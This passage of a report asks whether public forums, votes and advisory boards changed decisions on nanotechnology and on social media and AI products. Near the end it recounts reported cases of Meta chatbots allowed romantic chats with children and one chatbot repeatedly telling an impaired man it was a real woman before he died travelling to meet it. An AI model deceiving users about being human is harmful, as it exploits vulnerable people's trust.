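Gavelin and colleagues reply that influence on policy is too narrow a test, because people who take part may later act differently. In their best example, a lay participant in another of the six projects asked scientists whether she should put sunscreen containing nanoparticles on her children, and they could not tell her. One of them later wrote a grant proposal to study how cells respond to nanoparticles, and credited her question. This is direct testimony from the person who made the decision, which most of the projects lack. But only eight scientists gave interviews, all volunteers, and one grant proposal is a small return on several hundred thousand pounds.

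Some early advocates of public engagement later made more modest claims for it. In *Why should we promote public engagement with science?*, Stilgoe, Lock and Wilsdon (2014) call engagement a "necessary but insufficient" part of opening up science and its governance. Stilgoe had worked on the Nanodialogues, and Wilsdon had co-written the pamphlet that popularised the word "upstream".

#### The American forum

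The National Citizens' Technology Forum was larger and even less connected to a decision. In March 2008, 86 people in six panels across the United States discussed the use of nanotechnology to enhance human abilities. They met in person and took part in nine two-hour online sessions with experts, according to Foresight Institute's *US citizens weigh in on nanotechnology for human enhancement*. Each panel then wrote a report on its hopes and concerns, covering safety, health, the environment, economic effects and who should govern the technology. North Carolina State University's *Study Shows Increased Education on Nanotech, Human Enhancement Increases Public Concerns* reports that participants grew more worried as they learned more.

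Academics organised the National Citizens' Technology Forum. Hamlett, Cobb and Guston (2008) published the results in *National Citizens' Technology Forum*, through a research centre at Arizona State University that the National Science Foundation supported. When recruiting participants, the organisers said the aim was to produce recommendations for policymakers, but *The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement* acknowledges that there was "no formal or direct linkage" to any policymaker's decision. The forum did show that a consensus conference could work across a large country, mostly online, which was useful to researchers.

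### A research council that asked a question

In 2008 EPSRC was preparing to spend £15 million on nanotechnology for healthcare and wanted to concentrate the money on one or two areas. Well before the workshops, the Soft Machines post *Grand challenges for UK nanotechnology* announced that the programme would open the following summer and that EPSRC was commissioning a citizens' jury to help choose the areas.

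The result was a series of workshops rather than a jury. Soft Machines' *Public Engagement and Nanotechnology* reports that the research firm BMRB recruited 22 people in each of London, Sheffield, Glasgow and Swansea, and met each group twice that spring. Scientists, social scientists and EPSRC staff attended, and many participants took the presence of EPSRC staff as a sign that the council was serious. EPSRC had already asked academics, doctors and industry for ideas and narrowed these to six topics for the public to compare.

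| Possible use of nanotechnology | What participants thought | In the funding call? |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing disease or finding it early | First choice, because people could use the information to change how they live | Yes |
| Delivering drugs to the right part of the body | Second choice, because it could treat serious disease with fewer side effects | Yes |
| "Theranostics": devices that diagnose and treat automatically | The most misgivings, because patients would give up control | No |
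| Developing new drugs | Lukewarm, because drug companies seemed to gain most | No |
| Surfaces that kill bacteria and viruses | Lower priority | No |
| Materials that help the body regrow tissue | Lower priority | No |

Participants strongly supported medical nanotechnology in general and did not want excessive caution to hold it back. Their doubts about theranostics concerned who would be in control, and more safety data would not have resolved them. Patients who learn early that something is wrong can decide what to do, but they lose that choice if an implant adjusts their drug dose automatically.

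About a dozen experts advised EPSRC on its nanotechnology spending. They saw the results of the public consultation alongside advice from researchers, doctors and industry, and recommended the public's top two areas. EPSRC opened the programme in June 2008 (Corbyn, 2008, *Special deliveries get smaller*). Two months later, *Nanotech research funding halted by a thumbs-down from the public* (Corbyn, 2008) reported that this was thought to be the first case of its kind. Jones, who advised EPSRC, knew of no other public consultation, in Britain or elsewhere, that had tangibly determined research funding.

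The headline was exaggerated. Liam Blackwell, EPSRC's senior manager for nanotechnology, wrote to the newspaper that the council had not closed off any field. He said that scientists working on theranostics could still apply for its ordinary grants, and that the dialogue had "contributed to the decision" on where to focus one call for proposals.

#### How strong the evidence is

The connection is much clearer than for the NanoJury. EPSRC had to make a specific decision by a known date, was responsible for that decision, and had asked for the advice itself. In *Connecting public dialogue with policy in nanomedicine* (2008), Jones says the list of six topics also made the discussion more focused than in earlier exercises. Participants could rank the options, and anyone could compare their ranking with the funding call.

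EPSRC might still have made the same choice without the public's input. When Jones announced the programme, he gave drug delivery and rapid diagnosis as examples of what it might cover, so the experts may well have favoured both from the start. The omission of theranostics is better evidence of public influence. Jones told Corbyn that scientists had been excited by the idea, and that the public's reaction gave EPSRC "something to think about which was not obvious". But EPSRC had to drop at least four of the six topics, and it could have dropped theranostics without the public's input.

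The claim counts as traced on this report's scale of evidence. Jones knew how EPSRC made its decision and considered the other influences on it, but he also sat on the dialogue's steering committee, which made him close to the host.

EPSRC could also easily share this decision with participants, because it was going to spend the £15 million in any case and experts had approved all six options. Participants worried about whether publicly funded research would benefit the public or mostly private companies, but they could not vote on that. Jones said the process had been expensive and slow, and he did not expect EPSRC to repeat it for every decision. The council promised to tell applicants and reviewers about participants' concerns. Stilgoe, then at Demos, told Corbyn that the real test would be how different the research projects looked.

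### DuPont and Environmental Defense

In June 2005 the head of the chemical company DuPont and the president of Environmental Defense, a large American environmental group, published a joint newspaper column titled "Let's Get Nanotech Right". Within three months their organisations had agreed to write a safety procedure for nanomaterials, according to Environmental Defense and DuPont's *Nano Risk Framework*. They published a draft for comment and released the final version in June 2007. This was more a partnership than a forum, because Environmental Defense helped write the procedure instead of advising on it.

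Under the framework, a company should assess the risks of a nanomaterial before using it, from production to disposal, and reassess them when new data appear. Environmental Defense (2007) said the framework was for companies of any size, universities and regulators around the world. A year later, Environmental Defense Fund and DuPont (2008) reported more than 3,000 downloads from nearly 100 countries. Downloading the framework doesn't commit anyone to using it, so what DuPont did with it is more informative.

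DuPont applied the framework to several materials, including plastics containing carbon nanotubes and a form of iron for cleaning up pollution. Instrument Business Outlook's *Nanotechnology* reports that the company found it did not know enough about some of the iron's risks and postponed a test until it had more data. The 13 east Londoners had reached much the same conclusion about nanoparticles in contaminated land a year or so earlier, though there is no sign that DuPont knew of them. In a presentation, DuPont (2009) called the framework its "standard for nanotechnology".

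Postponing the test was a real decision about a possible product, and few of the lay panels led to one. But the evidence for this seems to rest on DuPont's own account, and a large chemical company would have assessed the risks of a new material in some way regardless. Outsiders can't tell whether DuPont would have gone ahead with the iron under its older procedures.

#### Why unions and campaigners refused to take part

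A coalition of unions and campaign groups rejected the framework on 12 April 2007, while it was still a draft. Technology Law Source's *Environmental Defense Not Green Enough According to New Coalition* (2007) lists the AFL-CIO (America's main union federation), the United Steelworkers, Greenpeace and the Natural Resources Defense Council among the coalition's members. In *An Open Letter to the International Nanotechnology Community at Large* (2007), the coalition called the proposal "fundamentally flawed" and urged everyone to reject what it called a public relations campaign.

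The coalition mainly objected to who was making the rules. Foresight Institute's *Environmental groups dispute about nanotechnology* quotes its objection to a process in which "industry and its allies" had usurped public participation in government oversight. Chen's *Nanotech Critics Warn Against Industry Self-Regulation* describes the critics' fear that a voluntary scheme would make the industry appear to be regulating itself and weaken the case for law. A good framework could do both more effectively than a bad one, so improving the draft would not have satisfied the critics, and they decided not to comment on it.

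Technology Law Source called this inconsistent, because the coalition had asked for "meaningful and open discussion". The criticism has some force, since the unions represented people who might breathe in these particles at work, and their comments could have made the procedure safer. But DuPont and Environmental Defense had chosen each other as partners and set the terms before inviting anyone else. If the unions had commented, DuPont could also have cited their involvement when it argued about regulation.

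### Germany's NanoKommission

The German government brought industry and its critics together from the start. Ökopol's *Scientific concept and organization of stakeholder conferences* reports that in 2006 the government set up the NanoKommission, a stakeholder dialogue of about 20 people. It ran in two phases until 2011 and reported to the government after each. Its members came from companies, science, ministries, unions, churches, the medical profession, a women's association, and environmental and consumer groups (NanoKommission, 2011).

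In the first phase, members drew up principles for using nanomaterials responsibly. NanoKommission (2010) explains that companies and scientists were to apply these alongside existing law, which might need amending. In the second phase, members reviewed how industry was keeping its voluntary commitment and worked on criteria for judging the benefits and risks of particular products. The German Environment Ministry's *Röttgen* (2011) says the commission's working groups set out points of consensus and disagreement side by side.

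Lexgo's *German report on regulating nano materials* says that members failed to agree on how to define a nanomaterial, on a public register of products, or on labelling. These questions mattered most to companies because a definition determines which products a rule covers, and customers and campaigners can use a register or label to identify those products. Companies could accept principles and decide for themselves how to apply them, but a register would have exposed them to scrutiny even if they objected.

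The disagreement was still useful, because the government learned from it which questions it would have to settle by law. Much of that happened at the EU level. In 2009 the EU had already decided that cosmetics must mark nanomaterials in their ingredient lists, and in October 2011 the European Commission recommended a definition. German officials replaced the NanoKommission with two-day expert meetings and held fourteen of them between 2011 and 2023, according to the German Environment Ministry. It is hard to name a rule or product that this long dialogue changed.

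### The French debate that protesters stopped

France planned by far the largest exercise. Seven ministries commissioned a national debate on how to develop and regulate nanotechnology, and an independent public body, the Commission nationale du débat public, ran it from October 2009 to February 2010. The organisers scheduled 17 public meetings and hoped for 10,000 to 15,000 participants. They got 3,216 and held fewer than ten real discussions, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le gouvernement s'engage*. Protesters disrupted several meetings and forced the organisers to cancel others, and the last took place over the internet from what the newspaper called "bunkers".

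The best-known opponents were Pièces et main d'œuvre, an activist group from Grenoble, a centre of French nanotechnology research. Its *Aujourd'hui le nanomonde* carried an editorial titled "Participer, c'est accepter" ("To take part is to accept"). The group argued that the state had already chosen nanotechnology and was using the debate to make people accept it. If that was the purpose, critics who took part would only make the debate look fairer. The group also pointed to a 1989 national debate that had accompanied the break-up of the postal and telecommunications ministry.

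The protesters had a good case that the funding was already decided. In May 2009, five months before the debate's first meeting, the government had launched a €70 million plan to turn nanotechnology research into products, and nothing suggests that ministers were prepared to cancel it. However, the debate also covered regulation, and people who wanted to ask about labels or safety at work lost their chance. A government speaker in parliament, quoted by the Assemblée nationale, blamed a few fanatics for "a denial of democracy".

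Disruption was not the only reason for the low attendance. Pièces et main d'œuvre calculated from the official records that the first seven meetings drew only 200 to 300 people each, and said residents of the host cities had seen no posters or leaflets. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *La balle dans le camp de l'État* likewise says the protests did not fully explain the low turnout.

#### What the government did next

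The organisers delivered their report on 13 April 2010. In a written answer to the Assemblée nationale, the government said it now had to set out its plans, and it later announced a series of commitments. The most important measure was a compulsory register. Since 2013, companies that make, import or distribute at least 100 grams of a nanomaterial a year in France have had to declare the quantity and uses of the material to the state. France was the first European country to require this. The NanoKommission's members had failed to agree on a similar requirement.

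France would probably have introduced the register even if no meeting in the debate had been disrupted, or if none had been held. In the summer of 2009, parliament passed the law that ordered the debate, and Article 42 of that law also set the goal of making companies declare their nanomaterials within two years.

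## Did user votes, advisory councils and an oversight board change social media companies' decisions?

In France, parliament had settled the main point before the nanotechnology debate began. Social media companies can decide before a debate even more easily, because they write their own rules and can change them for billions of people in a day. Since 2009, two of them have given outsiders varying amounts of power over those rules. Facebook let users vote on its terms, and Twitter consulted a council of outside organisations. Facebook, now Meta, later set up an Oversight Board that can overrule it on individual posts.

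Facebook went ahead with its own proposals after every user vote, and nobody seems to have traced a Twitter rule to the advice of its advisory council. The Oversight Board has reversed many of Meta's decisions about posts and helped change some of its rules, but it had no visible part in the company's largest recent policy change, in January 2025.

### Facebook's user votes

In February 2009 Facebook rewrote its terms of service without consulting its users, many of whom believed it was claiming permanent rights over their photos and messages. After an uproar, the company restored the old terms and promised users a say in the next version. Under the system it set up that year, Facebook would publish a proposed change and invite comments. If more than 7,000 users commented, Facebook had to hold a vote. The result was binding if more than 30% of active users took part, and advisory otherwise.

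Facebook held three votes:

| Vote | Users at the time | Votes needed to bind Facebook | Votes cast | Share backing Facebook's proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 200 million | 60 million | About 600,000 | Nearly 75% | Facebook adopted it |
| June 2012 | Over 900 million | About 270 million | 342,632 | 13% | Facebook adopted it |
| December 2012 | Over 1 billion | About 300 million | 668,872 | 12% | Facebook adopted it |

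In the first vote, users chose between the existing terms and new documents that Facebook had drafted. Most voters agreed with the company, so the result can't show whether Facebook would have accepted a defeat. Kobie's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* quotes researchers who called the exercise "democracy theatre" and thought its purpose was to "ward off future criticism".

The 2012 votes are a better test, because most voters opposed Facebook's proposals. In June, 297,883 people voted to keep the old terms, according to the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*, but the company adopted the new ones anyway. In December it proposed to share data with affiliates such as Instagram and to abolish the votes. An outside auditor confirmed that 589,141 people had voted against these changes, according to Schrage's *Our Site Governance Vote*, but Facebook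 adopted them the next day.

#### A threshold of 300 million

In principle, the rule gave users more power than almost any other company forum has offered. A large enough vote could have blocked a change to the contract that governed every account, including the change that ended voting. But for the December 2012 vote to be binding, about 300 million people had to take part, some 450 times the 668,872 who did. Even if all those voters had opposed the proposal, the result would have been only advisory. About 129 million people had voted in the American presidential election a month earlier, after a campaign that lasted most of the year, while Facebook gave its users seven days to vote.

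The threshold was a percentage of users, so it also became harder to reach as Facebook grew. The number of votes required rose from 60 million to 300 million in less than four years. Kobie reports that Facebook's general counsel, Ted Ullyot, said after the first vote that the company would lower the threshold. It was still 30% at the last vote.

Facebook could reasonably argue that 589,141 voters did not represent its billion users. People who vote on a privacy policy are likely to care more about privacy than most, and campaigners had urged users to comment to force the 2012 votes. But the company could have cheaply asked a random sample of its users the same question to find out whether the others agreed.

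Facebook also had an argument for ending the votes. Elliot Schrage, who ran its communications and public policy, pointed out before the June vote that regulators supervised the company much more closely than in 2009. Schrage's *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* mentions regular privacy audits under a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, and an audit by the Irish data protection authority. Regulators can impose penalties, which users could not, but they enforce the law, and users may object to terms that are legal.

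The comments may have achieved more than the votes. Schrage said Facebook had processed more than 150,000 comments since 2009 and made "dozens of substantive changes" in response. In December 2012 it added language explaining how it would share data with affiliates, and attributed the revisions to users' comments and to discussions with regulators. Outsiders can't tell which mattered more, or whether any of the changes went beyond clearer wording.

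The company made one clear retreat, in February 2009, when public anger forced it to abandon its original plan. It offered users a vote only afterwards, just as Shell's forum came after public anger had forced it to abandon its plan for the Brent Spar.

### Twitter's Trust and Safety Council

In 2016 Twitter formed a Trust and Safety Council, an advisory body that came to include around 100 organisations concerned with problems such as hate speech, child exploitation and suicide. O'Brien and Ortutay (2022), in *Musk's Twitter dissolves its Trust and Safety Council*, describe its members as volunteers who offered expertise but had no authority to make decisions and did not review disputes over particular posts. Patricia Cartes, whose job at Twitter had been to form the council, said members could tell the company how a new policy or product might affect people in their part of the world.

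A warning like that could well change a product before anyone outside the company sees it. Twitter often mentioned the council when it announced new rules but did not regularly publish the council's advice, so there is no list of recommendations to compare with what the company did. This makes any influence the council had very hard to establish.

Sixteen former members of Twitter's Trust and Safety Council described a "purely advisory role" in the *Joint Statement on the Disbanding of the Twitter Trust and Safety Council* (2022), published by the digital rights group CDT. They said they had no say over individual posts or over how much Twitter invested in fighting illegal content. They named no policy that the council had changed, but they were not trying to list its successes. They also had good reason to emphasise what they could not do. Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter that October,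 had amplified claims that members and past managers had failed to act against child exploitation, and members were receiving large amounts of abuse.

#### Dissolved by email

After the takeover, Twitter did not consult the full council and repeatedly rescheduled its meetings. On Thursday 8 December 2022, the company confirmed a meeting for the following Monday and promised an "open conversation". Three members announced their resignations the same day, saying that users' safety was declining. Less than an hour before the meeting was due to start, Twitter emailed the members that it was disbanding the council, which it called "not the best structure" for bringing in outside views.

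Senior staff had assured members that they wanted to continue the work, and may well have meant it. But the council's access depended on those staff, and many of them had left or lost influence since the sale. The council had no money of its own and no agreement that bound a new owner. Even a council that had shaped every rule for six years could have ended this way. There was also little public record of its advice, so outsiders could not easily check which of its suggestions the new management abandoned.

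Shortly after buying Twitter, Musk said he would form a "content moderation council" to help with major decisions, but he later dropped the idea and sometimes polled users instead. In November 2022 more than 15 million accounts voted on whether to reinstate Donald Trump, who had been banned since January 2021. A narrow majority said yes, and Musk restored the account the next day. Unlike Facebook in 2012, he did what the voters asked, but he had already said in May that he would reverse the ban, so the poll probably made little difference.

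### Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook announced its Oversight Board in 2018, when public trust in the company was very low, and the Board began work in 2020. Its members include academics, journalists and civil society figures. Meta pays for the Board through a trust and cannot dismiss its members.

Users who disagree with Meta's decision to remove a post or leave it up can appeal to the Board, which chooses a few cases and rules on them. Meta must carry out these rulings unless doing so would break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's general rules and systems. Meta may refuse, but it has promised to answer each recommendation publicly within 60 days. Constantin (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, reports a case in which the Board used both powers. It told Facebook to take down deepfakes of two people, a councillor in Scotland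 and a Muslim campaigner, and made nine recommendations.

When the Board overturns a decision, its influence is unusually easy to establish, because Meta had already decided what to do with the post, stood by its decision, and then had to do the opposite. Meta sometimes reverses its decision earlier, after the Board has selected the case, in what the Board calls a summary decision.

But the rulings cover only a tiny part of what Meta does. According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report*, people submitted 558,235 appeals that year and the Board issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals. The Board can affect most users only if Meta accepts its recommendations. Jan Penfrat of the campaign group European Digital Rights told AFP, in comments published by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, that effective oversight would have to be "a lot bigger and a lot faster", with power to change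 how the platforms work.

#### How many recommendations has Meta carried out?

*H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) reports that Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by 31 December 2025. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta says it has committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of them. That figure includes recommendations Meta agreed only to explore, some of which it later refused.

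The Board keeps its own count and asks Meta for proof. Its most recent detailed breakdown dates from August 2025, when it had made 317 recommendations. The categories add up to 315:

| Status according to the Board | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows that Meta carried it out in full | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows that Meta carried it out in part | 47 | 15% |
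| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done this or already does it, but has published no proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined after assessing feasibility | 12 | 4% |
| Meta declined | 34 | 11% |
| Meta left out or reframed the recommendation | 26 | 8% |

The Board's headline figure is 74%, close to Meta's 80%, and it also includes work in progress and things Meta says it already does. (The first four rows of the table add up to 77%.) Social Media Today misread the figure, reporting that Meta had "ultimately implemented 75%" of the recommendations. The Board could confirm full implementation of only 19%, or 34% including partial changes, though both numbers had risen since its previous annual report.

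Meta also publishes updates on open and recently closed recommendations. An appendix for the second half of 2025 has 89 entries, some covering several similar recommendations. It lists 21 entries as complete, 49 as in progress and 17 as long-term work. Meta had closed the other two and planned no further updates on them.

Meta can mark a recommendation "complete" without giving the Board what it asked for. Meta had replaced CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to see which posts were spreading, with its own Content Library. The Board wanted a survey showing that at least 75% of the researchers, journalists and campaigners with access to the new library could reasonably continue their work with it. Meta reported no such survey. It cited improvements to the library and discussions with users, and marked the recommendation as partly implemented and complete.

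Meta can also take years to make a change it fully accepts. In a 2023 case, the Board asked it to tell users that "medical condition", in its bullying rule, includes serious physical injury. Moderators already had this instruction, so Meta only needed to add a few words to the public rule. Meta agreed, but at the end of 2025 it was still reviewing the wording.

Other delays have larger consequences. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board called on Meta to publish measures of how well it protects elections. In October 2026 the Board complained that Meta still had not published any such measures (Oversight Board, 2026). Meta had recently removed the Instagram account of "No Kings", an American protest movement, by mistake, and restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was running for re-election.

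Like any adoption rate, these figures don't measure influence. For example, Meta began labelling AI-generated content in May 2024. The Board counts this among its achievements because it had recommended labels that February, in a case about an altered video of President Biden. But Meta announced a plan to label AI-generated images the day after the Board published its ruling, so it must have been working on the plan before then. There is better evidence that the Board influenced how Meta treated altered videos, since Meta later agreed with the Board that its old rule was too narrow.

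#### The word "shaheed"

The strongest evidence that the Board changed a general rule concerns "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr". Meta used to remove posts that applied it to anyone on its list of dangerous individuals, because it assumed the writer was praising that person. The word led to more removals under Meta's rules than any other. But people also use it in news reports, mourning and ordinary political argument.

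Meta reviewed the rule in 2020, but its staff could not agree on a replacement, so it later asked the Board for an opinion. In March 2024 the Board advised Meta to stop treating the word as a violation by default, and to remove a post containing it only if the post also contained a sign of violence, such as a picture of a weapon, or broke another rule. Meta accepted this advice and changed its instructions to moderators.

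The Board's data team then compared posts with more than 50,000 views from before and after the change, and found that the daily number containing the word had risen by 19.5%. Most forums can't offer this kind of evidence, which measures effects on users and not just changes to a company's rules. But the comparison had no control group, and the news was very different in the two periods. The later period began in October 2024, days after Israel killed Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of Hezbollah, whose supporters call him a martyr. The increase was probably due partly to the new rule and partly to many more people wanting to use the word.

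There is better evidence that the Board influenced the rule itself. Meta had failed to settle the question internally, asked for advice, and adopted a new approach that followed the advice. On the scale of evidence used for other forums, this counts as traced, because the account comes mainly from Meta and the Board. But Meta's public rules were still out of date at the end of 2025, so the recommendation did not meet the Board's own test for full implementation.

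Since early 2025, Meta has let users who break certain rules for the first time avoid a penalty by completing a short educational exercise. The Board had recommended something similar in 2022. Meta reports that nearly 3 million people started the exercise in the first three months and most finished it. We can be fairly sure that many people avoided a penalty, but the figures don't show whether they then broke fewer rules.

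### The January 2025 overhaul

On 7 January 2025, shortly before President Trump began his second term, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the company's biggest change to its content rules in years. Meta ended its professional fact-checking programme in the United States and replaced it with Community Notes, a system in which users add context to misleading posts. The company also stopped scanning for less severe violations and relaxed its rules on hateful speech, so that users could now, for example, call gay people mentally ill or refer to women as "household objects". Zuckerberg said the old approach had led to "too much censorship".

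There is no sign that Meta asked the Board for an opinion before changing several major policies at once, although it had done so earlier about how to treat a single Arabic word. The Board learned what the changes meant only afterwards. Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta's new hate speech policies* reports that critics asked what the point of an independent board was if Meta made such decisions alone. The Board's own first response, on the day of the announcement, was to welcome the news that Meta would revise its approach to fact-checking.

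The Board was much more critical in April, when it issued its first rulings on posts affected by the changes. The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* reports that the Board accused Meta of acting "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and said the company had not said publicly whether it had examined the risks to human rights. The Board agreed with Meta's decisions to leave up some posts about transgender people's access to bathrooms, but ordered it to remove others that contained racist slurs. Meta welcomed the rulings that favoured free expression and did not comment on the rest.

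The Board also made 17 recommendations. It asked Meta to find out how the new rules might harm LGBTQIA+ people and users outside the West, reduce those risks, and report on its progress every six months. It also asked Meta to remove the term "transgenderism" from its hateful conduct policy and to publish regular assessments of Community Notes. It did not ask Meta to restore the old rules as a whole.

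Meta answered in June, within its 60-day limit. It said it was assessing whether it could carry out the recommendations about the effects of the new rules and about the word "transgenderism". Nearly a year later, Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* (2026) still gave the same answer. On Community Notes, the company said at the end of 2025 that it was working out how best to share information. So Meta kept its promise to respond, but on these points it had neither made a decision nor changed the overhaul.

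Meta might have eased the rules on hateful speech even if the Board had spent months advising against it. Zuckerberg was trying to repair relations with Trump, and conservatives had demanded such changes for years. But if Meta had consulted the Board in advance, it would have had to explain its reasons and its assessment of the risks before the new rules took effect.

#### Advice on what happened next

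In November 2025 Meta asked the Oversight Board for advice on Community Notes, but only on what to consider when deciding which countries to leave out as it expanded the system beyond the United States. The request did not cover whether Meta should replace fact-checkers in the first place. The Board advised particular caution in places with repressive governments, political violence, disinformation networks or risky elections, and told Meta to test the system before expanding it.

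In September 2026 Meta announced tests of Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that the system could eventually replace professional fact-checking there. The Oversight Board (2026) credited Meta with following its advice to test first. Meta's decision to test shows little influence by the board, since Meta had tested the system in the United States before receiving any such advice.

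The Board had not yet received the first report it had requested on how Meta would assess each country's risks. It also went beyond the question it was given and urged Meta not to treat Community Notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking, partly because note writers often rely on fact-checkers' work. The tests were still under way that autumn, so this advice could still affect what Meta does.

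### The Board's scope and its money

Meta has given the Board more to review since the overhaul. In the second half of 2025 the Board took its first case about Meta's decision to disable an account. Users who lose their accounts can lose years of messages and photos, and small businesses can lose customers. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026) reports that the Board found "serious questions" about due process.

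The Board has also begun to look beyond Meta. In July 2026 it published research on whether leading AI models restrict free expression, its first study not directly related to social media moderation. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* notes that the tests included one of Meta's models and Meta had no role in the research. But the Board has no binding power over AI companies, and other social media companies have shown little interest in giving it any. In *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a review of its first five years, the Board acknowledged that no other platform had set up similar independent oversight and said that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like" from Meta.

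The Oversight Board's funding has become less certain. Meta committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022, and later extended its support through 2027. In spring 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the budget significantly, planned further cuts and had told members it might stop paying after 2028. Meta was also referring fewer cases and policy questions to the Board. In May, the Board's co-chair announced that Meta would fund the Board through 2028 and continue to refer cases (Carozza, *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*). The amount was not disclosed (Tolomia, 2026, *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*).

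Meta pays the money into a trust and cannot take it back or use it for anything else. This protects the Board from the kind of sudden dismissal that ended Twitter's council, and lets it criticise Meta without risking this year's budget. However, Meta does not have to pay for another year once the money runs out, and members who want the Board to continue after 2028 know that Meta will decide whether it does.

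## Do the public forums that technology companies now sponsor change their products?

Besides funding the Oversight Board, Meta asks ordinary people for advice in what it calls Community Forums. It held five between 2022 and 2025, with 9,680 participants in total. By March 2026 it had named one product change that came out of them, a tool that detects abusive speech in virtual reality. OpenAI and Anthropic each consulted about 1,000 people on how their AI models should behave, and each made a small change that it attributes to the public. The same companies made much larger changes to their products in those years in response to pressure from journalists, politicians and investors, and to the results of their own safety tests.

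### Meta's Community Forums

Meta chooses the topic of each forum and considers a topic suitable if it is important to society, involves hard trade-offs and has several possible solutions. Meta and Stanford then hold the forum as an online deliberative poll, with discussion groups of eight to ten people. Participants receive help with equipment, internet access or childcare if they need it. Stanford publishes the results, and Meta's forum staff take them to the teams that write its policies and build its products.

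Meta's description of that last step is much vaguer than the rest. It includes no deadline and no requirement that a product team reply.

| Forum | Participants | Question | Main result | Effect Meta has named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate misinformation, 2022 | 257 in five countries | How to treat misleading climate content | Meta mainly reports lessons about running forums | Helped Meta plan larger forums |
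| Harassment in virtual reality, 2022 | 6,488 in 32 countries | How far platform owners are responsible for acting | Support for platform owners acting in members-only spaces | Mute assist |
| Generative AI, 2023 | 1,545 in four countries | Which principles should guide chatbots | Human-like chatbots are acceptable if people are informed | None |
| Generative AI, 2024 | 887 in five countries | How AI agents should personalise their service and interact with users | Agents may remember past conversations if users know and have control | None |
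| AI agents, 2025 | 503 in two countries | How people should use agents, and where they see most value | Agents suit routine tasks; users should approve risky ones | None |

Meta has promised to publish updates on the effects of each forum. When it revised several of its forum pages in March 2026, mute assist was still its only example of an effect. Meta says the forums often deal with long-term questions, so their results may inform several decisions over the years. That is a fair defence of the 2025 forum, which was then four months old, but it is less convincing for the climate forum, which was nearly four years old, especially as Meta reports on hundreds of separate recommendations from its Oversight Board.

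Part of the problem is that a deliberative poll produces percentages rather than a list of requests that people could track. Meta would have to decide and announce which results call for action before anyone could calculate an adoption rate.

#### Mute assist

Meta says the forum on harassment "played a direct role" in adding mute assist to Horizon, its platform for shared virtual worlds, many of them built by users. Mute assist automatically detects speech in public worlds and is one of the tools Meta offers to the people who build them.

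Meta has not explained what that role was. The company was already under pressure to address harassment, because a woman testing Horizon in late 2021 had complained that another user groped her avatar. In February 2022, ten months before the forum, Meta introduced an invisible boundary that keeps avatars apart. Since it was already adding safety features, it might well have added automatic speech detection next without the forum.

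The tool also fits the forum's question only loosely. Participants considered how responsible a platform owner such as Meta should be for handling harassment, and Meta says it chose to focus on closed spaces. Mute assist works in public spaces, and Meta presents it as a tool for creators. People who wanted the company itself to act in members-only worlds did not get that. The claim rates "matched" at best on the evidence scale used for the other forums.

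Meta has since scaled back its plans for Horizon. In February 2026 it said it would make Horizon Worlds almost entirely mobile. In March it announced the end of the virtual-reality version, but it reversed that decision within days after users objected, and said that existing worlds would remain available. The complaints led to a bigger change than any Meta has credited to its forums.

#### Human-like chatbots

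In the 2023 forum, majorities in all four countries accepted chatbots that behave like humans, as long as people are informed. A few weeks earlier, in September 2023, Meta had already launched 28 AI characters with names, faces and personalities, several of them played by celebrities. The forum could therefore influence how Meta ran such characters but not whether it introduced them.

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rules for staff and contractors on what its chatbots were allowed to say. The rules permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and placed no restriction on chatbots claiming to be real people. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine.

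These rules were hard to reconcile with the forum's main condition. Participants had accepted human-like chatbots for people who know they are talking to a chatbot, and a chatbot that claims to be human undermines that knowledge. The same day, Reuters reported that a cognitively impaired man from New Jersey had died after a fall on his way to meet a Meta chatbot. The chatbot had repeatedly assured him that it was a real woman and had given him an address in New York.

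Meta labelled these chats as AI at the top of the screen, so it arguably informed people and met the condition as participants worded it. But participants probably would not have been satisfied with a label that the chatbot itself contradicted, and Meta could have asked them.

The passages about children are a different problem, because adults' approval of human-like chatbots in general can't justify a chatbot flirting with a child. Companies don't need a forum to learn that the public would object to this, and Meta itself called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with its policies.

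Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. A US senator announced an investigation the day after the story appeared, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies later that month. By the end of August Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers, and in October it announced new parental controls. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters, shortly before a trial in New Mexico over child safety on its platforms. The sequence clearly suggests that the press, politicians and the courts prompted these changes. The forum had reported more than a year earlier, and Meta has not credited it with any of them.

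#### Remembering conversations

Some of Meta's other decisions do match what participants wanted. In January 2025, for example, it began letting its AI assistant use details from earlier conversations to personalise its answers. Participants in 2023 and 2024 had supported this, provided that people knew about it. However, OpenAI had started testing a similar memory feature in ChatGPT in February 2024, and Meta had strong commercial reasons to match it. The agreement with participants is therefore weak evidence that the forums influenced Meta's decision.

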